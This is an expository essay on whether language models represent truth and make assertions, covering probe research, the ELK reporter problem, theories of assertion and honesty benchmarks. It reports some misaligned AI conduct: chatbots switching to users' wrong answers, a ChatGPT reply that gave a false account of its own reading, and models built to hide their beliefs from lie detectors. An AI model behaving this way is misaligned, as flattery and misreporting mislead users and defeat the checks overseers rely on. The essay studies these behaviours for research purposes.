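Truth probes do worse on sentences that require the model to count. In Poulis and colleagues' tests, the probe trained on simple sentences about cities also worked on conjunctions such as "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany". It failed on sentences that state exactly how many cities in a list of five are German, for example when the list contains Munich, Dortmund and three cities from other countries. A probe trained on such sentences scored 0.82, so the model had enough information to judge them. But a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A simple probe would therefore work worst when used to check a model's reasoning.

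Researchers have studied conditionals less. Ying and colleagues' logical statements include "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C", and probes for the other kinds of truth worked well on this set. Such statements are true whatever A, B and C stand for, so they don't show how a probe would classify "If Madrid is the capital of Spain, the government sits in Madrid", which depends on the kind of inference that Sellars and Brandom consider central to meaning.

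There is also evidence that models conflate truth with valid inference. The argument "All birds can swim; penguins are birds; so penguins can swim" has a false premise and a true conclusion, but it is valid because of its form. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) compared the direction that separates valid from invalid arguments with the one that separates plausible from implausible statements. Their similarity was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Comparisons with other concepts gave values between −0.17 and 0.13. A probe fitted to either validity or plausibility could therefore partly pick up the other.

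### How far one direction extends

Bao and colleagues tested uniformity by applying probes trained on simple statements to question answering. They had a model answer each trivia question 20 times and kept the answers that the probe rated as more likely true than false. Accuracy rose from 55.3 percent for all answers to 64.1 percent for the kept ones. About four in five of the discarded answers were wrong, so the probe was useful. But it discarded so few that nearly two-thirds of all the false answers were kept.

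Ying and colleagues found that probes for any of their five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but failed on two tests involving lies, with scores near 0.55. In one test, the model answered a science or mathematics question, then answered it again for a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. The team counted switching to the user's answer as a lie. That label is questionable, because a model might reasonably give weight to someone who says they have a PhD in the subject, and so change its assessment rather than hide it.

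In the other test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the team counted true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. With the labels reversed, a probe that tracked truth regardless of the prompt would score near 0, and one that tracked compliance with expectations would score near 1. The probes scored near 0.55, which suggests that they largely stopped separating true statements from false ones under this prompt. A probe trained on this test scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Undoing the label reversal makes that 0.72, so the probe still partly separates true ordinary statements from false ones.

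A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain both general truth directions and ones specific to a subject. They also offer a measure of how similar two directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ are:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ records how the activations vary in the test data. This measure predicts almost perfectly how well a probe works on another dataset ($R^2 = 0.98$). That is less surprising than it sounds, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one of them is nearly perfect there and the other agrees with it, the other must be good too.

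The direction also changes with the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple sentences about cities, the truth directions were almost at right angles to the ones they had found without the question. Adding the question also made probes trained on arithmetic work better on facts about cities. In November 2026, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* still described researchers as divided over whether truth has one direction or several.

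In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested stability by adding statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and others used invented words, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The team retrained probes with some of these statements labelled as true, and separately put 100 of them in a prompt before asking about real facts. They then measured the share of true statements that a probe or model had accepted before and now rejected.

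Across 21 models, the invented statements generally caused more rejections than the fictional ones. When the statements were in the prompt, models often rejected more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted. The probe version of the test retrains a probe and leaves the model unchanged, so it measures only how closely the model's activations for invented statements resemble those for true ones. In the prompt version, models could answer "neither true nor false", which counted as a rejection. After a hundred sentences about places like Norminsk, a model might give that answer because the conversation seems to be about an imaginary world, even if its representation of the real one hasn't changed.

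### Whether changing the direction changes the output

To test use, researchers alter the activations while the model is running. They add a multiple of the direction, positive or negative, and let the model continue:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true or false, and changed the activations for true statements to resemble those for false ones, or the reverse. This changed the probabilities the models assigned to the answers "True" and "False", which is some evidence that the models use the information the probe detects.

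More recently, however, Ying and colleagues found that steering along subject-specific directions made a model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. So the direction that best meets the standard of uniformity did worse on the standard of use. A probe could therefore work on every subject by detecting something the model does not use.

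*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes replacing a model's encoded belief with a different one during a recommendation task. In layers 18 to 25, the replacement usually changed the model's recommendation when the new belief implied that it should, while inserting a random vector had almost no effect. In later layers, a probe could still read the belief, but replacing it no longer changed the recommendation because the model had already completed the step that used it.

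Successful steering doesn't establish what the direction represents, because pushing a model towards the word "False" would also change its answers to true-or-false questions. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a stricter test. Suppose someone wants to stay dry in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation is affecting the model's conclusions as a belief would. This is close to testing whether the representation has an inferential role.

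### Four things a truth probe might be tracking

People can label only sentences whose truth they know, so a probe trained on their labels could be tracking what people believe rather than what is true. If some of those labels are wrong, a probe for popular belief will fit the labels better than a probe for truth.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a more general version of the problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe. The system's prediction would take the tampering into account, but the people watching would see nothing wrong. They therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal states. They train it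 on simple cases where they are confident of the answer.

Two different reporters fit these examples. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers agree whenever people judge correctly, so training doesn't favor the translator. If a person mislabels even one example, the simulator fits the training data better. The two disagree when a thief fools the camera, which is when people most need the answer.

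Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposed test that uses two situations with identical video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while a direct translator can give different answers. But to build such a pair, someone must know what happened, and a reporter that simulates this better-informed person would also pass.

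A probe on a language model might respond to whether a sentence is true, widely believed, likely to appear in text, or believed by its author. The table gives sentences that have some of these properties but not others.

| Sentence and setting | True | Widely believed | Likely to be written | Believed by its author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Madrid is not in Peru", in an atlas | yes | yes | no | yes |
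| "Bats are blind", in casual talk | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "4,817 × 263 = 1,266,871", in a careful calculation | yes | no, since few have a view | no | yes |
| "The bridge is intact", from a spy who has just blown it up | no | no | yes | no |
| "Human cells have 48 chromosomes", in a 1930 textbook | no | no | yes | yes |

There is fairly good evidence that probes do not simply detect likelihood instead of truth. A probe that Poulis and colleagues trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on three sets of sentences about cities, one of them negated, so it must have scored at least 0.88 on the negated set. A probe for likelihood would probably do badly on that set, since people have more reason to write that Paris is not in some nearby country than that it is not in Australia. Truth and likelihood may still overlap somewhat. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes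 a control dataset for which researchers label words in non-factual text as likely or unlikely. Probes trained on it could partly separate true statements from false ones, depending on how the researchers processed the model's internal states.

It is less clear whether probes track the author's beliefs. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), Nitish Joshi and colleagues argue that models learn to recognize truthful and untruthful kinds of author. If so, a probe might respond to signs of a truthful author. One of Bao and colleagues' results counts against this. They put five answered questions before the one they were testing, and the probe's results were almost the same whether all five answers were right or the last three were wrong. The prompt about a dishonest person had a large effect, though, so explicit information about the speaker may matter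 more than a few mistakes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) sets up a more direct test by comparing statements that people of a past era believed with statements they considered false. When a model plays someone from that era, the probe's output should differ between the two kinds of statement if it tracks the author's beliefs, but not if it tracks truth.

The spy's sentence requires a model that says one thing and represents another. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 reasoning models of this kind and confirmed their hidden beliefs from their written reasoning. Probes that had worked on ordinary models prompted to lie did much worse on these. A detector that read the written reasoning had an average accuracy of 82 percent across lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current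 detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

"True" is hardest to separate from "widely believed". Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture the overlap between the two. A model trained only on biology from before 1956 would contain nothing that marks "46 chromosomes" as true, so no probe could find it. A model can represent the two differently only where it has some way of reaching the truth besides repeating what people wrote, as in arithmetic. Suppose every book in the corpus misprinted the product of 4,817 and 263, and the model could still calculate it. Researchers could then test whether a direction fitted to sentences about cities favours the printed number or the correct one.

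## Whether a model's output is an assertion

Even if a probe shows that a model represents "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as true, this doesn't settle whether the model asserts the sentence when it outputs it. Stone and Stojnić think the sentence is meaningful and true in Claude's output, but they set aside whether Claude itself means anything by it. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, points out that a model whose words refer can still produce false or unstable claims, and turns from reference to assertion, commitment and accountability.

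Suppose a chatbot outputs "Every government sits in its country's capital". A user objects that the Dutch government sits in The Hague although the capital is Amsterdam, and the chatbot withdraws the claim. The next day it outputs the same sentence to another user. Theories of assertion disagree about whether the chatbot asserted anything on either day.

### Commitment, knowledge and belief

On one account, to assert something is to commit oneself to it. *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro 2018) traces this idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared assertion to swearing an affidavit. A person who swears a false affidavit faces penalties, and in ordinary talk a person who asserts something false loses reputation for telling the truth. Being liable to a penalty isn't enough to make an act an assertion, because someone who bets on snow also loses if none falls.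 Peirce answered that an asserter, unlike a bettor, intends to give others a reason to believe what is asserted.

Brandom replaces the penalty with a duty to respond. An asserter must meet a fair challenge by giving evidence, showing that the challenge fails, or withdrawing the claim. Shapiro illustrates the difference with a detective who promises to eat a hat if Smith turns out to be innocent. If someone asks for evidence of Smith's guilt, the detective can perhaps reply "Just wait and you'll see". That reply would not be enough from a detective who had asserted that Smith is guilty. An assertion also gives listeners permission to make the claim themselves. Both the duty and the permission last until the speaker withdraws the assertion.

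Timothy Williamson defines assertion by the rule that one should assert only what one knows. A speaker who breaks the rule still asserts something, but does so incorrectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, some philosophers think the standard varies, with some contexts requiring knowledge and others only justified belief.

On a third account, assertion expresses belief. The philosopher Bernard Williams concluded from this that machines could not assert anything, as Mallory (2023) reports in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. Williams held that speakers can assert something sincerely only if they could have chosen to say what they don't believe, and he thought machines lacked the will to make this choice.

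| Account | What a model needs | What goes wrong when the chatbot repeats its claim |
|---|---|---|
| Liability (Peirce) | Something to lose if the claim is false | It risks its reputation on a claim that a user has refuted |
| Duty to respond (Brandom) | A duty to defend or withdraw the claim | It takes on a commitment it can't defend |
| Knowledge rule (Williamson) | Outputs that the rule applies to | It breaks the rule, as it did the day before |
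| Expression of belief (Moore, Williams) | Beliefs, and outputs that express them | Either the withdrawal was insincere or the old belief came back |

Neri Marsili argues that machine outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. This would explain why people feel that models assert things in one sense but not in another. But a user cannot learn from it who is responsible for a false claim.

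### Withdrawing a claim for the right reason

A person with severe amnesia could behave just as the chatbot does, accepting the Dutch counterexample on Monday and repeating the claim on Tuesday. We would say that this person made the same false assertion twice. Forgetting a correction therefore doesn't show that the chatbot asserted nothing.

The reason for the withdrawal matters more. Stone and Stojnić cite work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that chatbots frequently switch from correct answers to inaccurate ones when users challenge them. A better test would use bad objections as well as good ones. Suppose a chatbot withdraws 90 percent of its false claims after a good objection, and 85 percent of its true claims after a bad one. The quality of the objection then makes only a 5-point difference, so the chatbot is mostly responding to being challenged, whether or not the objection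 is good. On Brandom's account, a speaker who receives a bad objection should explain why it fails.

Amanda Guinzburg's exchange with ChatGPT shows how a retraction can go wrong. According to ChatGPT's output, it was reading "every word" of her essays. After she pointed out that it had quoted lines she never wrote, it replied with a promise of a full and honest response and an explanation that it could usually read articles on Medium but had trouble with Substack. Stone and Stojnić report that it hadn't read the Medium articles either. The reply had the form of a retraction, but it replaced one false account with another. A person who did this would be failing in a duty to respond, but we would have to show that ChatGPT had that duty before we could say the same of it.

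Fenoglio (2026) holds in *Asymmetric Communication* that no behaviour could show that a model's output is an assertion. On this view, a speaker has commitments only by occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction the speaker, and where losing entitlement to a claim has consequences for the speaker. Similarly, a twelve-year-old may understand a contract perfectly and still be unable to sign a binding one. Fenoglio thinks that only people currently occupy such positions and that making models more capable won't change that. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position. If Fenoglio is right, the test with good and bad objections measures whether a model is fit to be an asserter, and people would still have to decide to treat it as one.

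### Responsibility and sanctions

Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, argues that models can't yet occupy this position because nobody can hold them responsible. Using language requires following its rules, not just happening to behave in line with them. People learn to follow rules from others who praise and blame them, as when someone gets angry with a roommate for eating their leftovers. Sambrotta holds that a machine cannot appreciate blame as punishment or praise as reward. *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (Sambrotta, 2026) calls model outputs "degenerate speech acts" because they imitate assertion, including its reasons and retractions, without anyone taking on the commitments.

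In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) reach a similar conclusion about current models. They hold that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing things, and that the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. They think the outputs of a model that has only learned to predict text lack this function. Fine-tuning for correctness may supply it, but users still can't sanction the model. In the example, the user couldn't sanction the chatbot, because the correction had no effect after the conversation ended. A complaint might lead the company to retrain the model, but the company would decide whether the correction counted.

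It is unclear what a sanction has to do to its target. Sambrotta's version requires the target to have something like the capacity to suffer or enjoy. Peirce's penalty, a loss of reputation, seems easier for a chatbot to incur, since users can stop trusting it. But people also stop trusting a thermometer that reads ten degrees too high, and thermometers don't assert anything. A chatbot might differ from a thermometer if it responded to the loss of trust by recording the correction about The Hague, becoming more careful with similar claims and telling later users about the exception. People disagree about whether such a response is enough without any feeling, and better engineering won't resolve that disagreement.

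Brandom himself was more open to machines. In an interview with Frápolli and Wischin (2019), *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI*, he saw no reason in principle why computers couldn't take part in human discourse, and rejected the idea that they would have to be conscious. He said they were already "second-class members" of the community. Full members must track commitments and entitlements separately, along with how both pass between claims and between speakers. Brandom thought the greatest technical obstacle was reasoning in which new information can defeat a good inference, and he wasn't sure that neural networks were suited to it. He was speaking in 2018, and a current chatbot can easily drop the inference from "Amsterdam is the capital" to "The government sits in Amsterdam" when a user mentions The Hague. Keeping track of commitments from one conversation to the next now looks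 harder.

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2026) places chatbots in an intermediate category, "proto-assertors". Sambrotta explains this as a comparison with children who are beginning to speak, and replies that a child partly grasps norms of inference, whereas a model responds only to norms about which tokens occur together. This reply infers what a model has learned from how developers trained it, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that when a parent tells a child that an animal is a cat and not a dog, the child can remember this and use it the next day, but the chatbot in the example cannot.

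*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that performing speech acts requires understanding other minds, which in turn requires a causal theory of them, and that models cannot learn causal relations. That last claim is most plausible for models trained only on text. It is harder to defend for systems that developers train by letting them act and observe the results.

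### Speaking for a company, and pretending

A spokesperson can make assertions on a company's behalf, and perhaps a chatbot can too. Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use AI systems to generate such proxy assertions. Suppose a railway's chatbot tells a passenger that her ticket is refundable. The railway chose to answer customers through a chatbot, so she can reasonably treat the claim as the railway's own and expect a refund.

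This works less well for a general chatbot. The company that runs it has no position on most of what it outputs, and Sambrotta objects that in ordinary conversations the chatbot isn't speaking for any identifiable person or organization. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that speakers make commitments to the particular people they are talking to. A listener can ask the person who told her something why she should believe it. The company can compensate her for a false answer, but it may be unable to tell her why she should have believed it, because nobody there considered the claim. If the company hears about the error concerning The Hague and does nothing, we can blame it when the error is repeated, though more as the maker of a faulty product than as a speaker.

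Mallory proposes that users engage in make-believe. Someone who says that Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot invites listeners to imagine Italy as a boot, and they learn where a real town is. Similarly, a user who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso imagines a speaker who answers "Ouagadougou", and learns a real fact. Mallory compares this to learning from scientific instruments and models. On this account, the chatbot that repeats its mistake is like an actor playing Othello, who trusts Iago again at every performance. Mallory also holds that the output is literally meaningless, but the make-believe account of assertion doesn't require this claim, since an actor's lines have their ordinary meaning.

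Mallory's main evidence is a story about ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He thought she was deluded, but she had watched him build the program for months, so it is more plausible that she was imagining a therapist. But many users today seem to trust a chatbot's answer about a country's capital as they trust a calculator, without imagining that anyone is telling them anything.

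### Robin and the side gate

G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though the sentence could be true. Asserting that it is raining implies that the speaker believes it, which the speaker then denies. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet and then adds "but I don't believe that".

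Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this contrast in *Assertion and Belief* to test whether models connect assertion with belief. They tested 11 open-weight models from three families and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with reasoning on and off. They selected 200 model-generated statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and had a character called Robin say each one, followed by "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". They asked the models whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the "okay" version most often, Moore's version less often and the contradiction least often, which is the same order in which people rank them. Rewording Moore's version didn't make any family of models accept it more often, so the models weren't simply reacting to a familiar string of words.

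The team then put Robin in a classroom, where Robin read the statement from a worksheet before commenting on it. As a control, the team sometimes had Robin say "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", where "It's my turn" was not on the worksheet. The table gives the change in how often models accepted each sentence, in percentage points.

| Sentence | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
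| Moore's version, with the statement on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| "Okay" version | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The models therefore responded mainly to whether Robin was asserting the statement or reading it.

Zheng and colleagues also asked what Robin would be likely to say in 12 situations. In one, Robin has good evidence for a statement, but a feeling makes Robin believe the opposite. For example, inspections might show that a glass skywalk is safe, while Robin still believes that it isn't. Under a rule that people should assert what their evidence supports, Robin may say that the skywalk is safe, but under a rule that they should assert what they believe, Robin should say that it isn't. The Qwen, Gemma and Claude models fitted the belief rule better, while the K2 models fitted both rules equally well when reasoning. The study didn't test Williamson's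 knowledge rule.

But the models didn't apply their rule consistently. When they judged which situations could have led Robin to utter Moore's sentence, they often included ones where, by their own earlier ratings, Robin would never say it. They did this for 2 to 34 percent of such situations without reasoning, depending on the model family, and for 27 to 58 percent with reasoning. The researchers also analysed 1,741 samples of the models' written reasoning. In 70 percent of the samples where the prompt gave no context, the models rejected the sentence by citing a rule, such as Moore's paradox itself. In none did they use Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what Robin could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. They acknowledge that written reasoning may misrepresent how a model reached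 its answer. Larger models may also do better.

Even perfect scores would show only that models can apply the rules of assertion to Robin. A model's own outputs could still have no connection to belief, just as someone can know the rules of chess without playing. Suppose a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and then, asked something else, "I am a language model and have no beliefs". Together these amount to Moore's sentence, yet few users would find them absurd. Those users either ignore the disclaimer or never took the claim about Madrid to express a belief.

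### Indifference to truth and tests of honesty

In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that models are indifferent to whether their outputs are true. They take the term "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by people who don't care whether what they say is true. He distinguished this from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

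One objection is that only something capable of caring about truth can be indifferent to it in Frankfurt's sense. A weaker version of the charge avoids this objection by describing only how outputs depend on internal states. As before, let $S(p)$ mean that the system states $p$, and let $B(p)$ mean that it represents $p$ as true. A system is indifferent about $p$ if

$$P(S(p) \mid B(p)) = P(S(p) \mid \neg B(p))$$

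An honest system states none of the claims it doesn't represent as true, a habitual liar states more of these than of the claims it does represent as true, and an indifferent system states both at the same rate. Indifference can vary with the situation. Suppose that, in answer to a plain question, a model states 95 percent of the claims it represents as true and 3 percent of the others. If a prompt that rewards a certain answer changes these figures to 60 and 55 percent, the model is close to indifferent under pressure but not when asked plainly.

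The charge is too sweeping for models that often decline to answer questions they would get wrong. Voss reported that Gemini 4 Carbon declined to answer nearly all the questions it did not get right. Its outputs therefore depended on something related to truth.

Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark tests whether a model's statements depend on its beliefs by comparing those it makes with no incentive to mislead with those it makes under pressure. They found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, which suggests that greater accuracy doesn't by itself make a model's statements match what it represents. But counting a contradiction as a lie assumes that the model was asserting something. If a prompt tells a model to write as a company's spokesperson and deny a fault in a product, its denial might be a lie, a proxy assertion or a line in a play. The effect on a user who sees only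 the denial is the same in each case, so there is good reason to measure such denials whether or not they count as lies.

The comparison also works only if the answer given without pressure reveals what the model believes. A model with a hidden belief, like those Cooney built more recently, could give the same false answer with and without pressure, and so pass a consistency test while being dishonest.

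Models may also present claims with more force than they have support for. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four language models. The models' essays used more rhetorical devices relative to signs of evidence, and phrases that only make a show of hesitation appeared at about twice the density found in the human essays. These measures of style don't show how much evidence a model had for any claim, but they suggest that readers shouldn't rely on a model's tone to judge how firmly to believe it.

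### Whether post-training can create a norm

Post-training changes how often models state falsehoods. Whether it gives them a norm of truthfulness depends on what they do when a false answer would win more approval than a true one.

The best case that training on raters' approval creates only a pattern starts from what that training rewards. Suppose a model can work out the correct answers to 100 questions, and raters are right about 95 of them. The raters will approve of 95 answers if the model always answers correctly, and all 100 if it gives whatever they believe. The training therefore slightly favours agreeing with raters over stating the truth. Stone and Stojnić describe the flattery and false agreement that users see in chatbots as a natural side effect of such training. Sambrotta adds that people who correct a child treat the child as having made a commitment and as answerable for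 it. A reward model scores a response, and nobody has to regard the response as anyone's claim.

The best case that training on feedback creates a norm of truthfulness starts from a comparison with children. They also learn honesty from approval, and from parents who are sometimes wrong, yet we don't conclude that adults care only about approval. When a program checks the answers, agreeing with a mistaken rater earns a model no reward. Having a norm also involves treating departures from it as mistakes, and models can do something like this. They reject bad steps in their own proofs, and a reasoning model may correct an answer before anyone has seen it. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that such training can give a model the function of stating truths, a false statement is a failure even when it pleases the rater.

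This second case is fairly strong for mathematics and programming, where checks are reliable. For most other subjects, the two cases predict the same outputs as long as raters are right, so only raters' mistakes can distinguish them. Researchers could train a model with raters who all believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and give it access to an accurate atlas. If the model learned to output "Sydney", that would suggest that training had taught it to output what raters approve of. If it continued to output "Canberra", cited the atlas when raters objected, and withdrew the claim only when someone showed that the atlas was out of date, it would be behaving as a norm of truthfulness requires.

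On Brandom's and Fenoglio's accounts, that behaviour would still not count as a commitment until people held the model to its claims and their challenges had lasting consequences for it. A developer could meet part of this requirement by letting a well-supported correction from one user change what the model tells later users. But this would also let a persistent user with a bad argument spread an error to everyone, so it would be safe only if the model already responded to the quality of objections.
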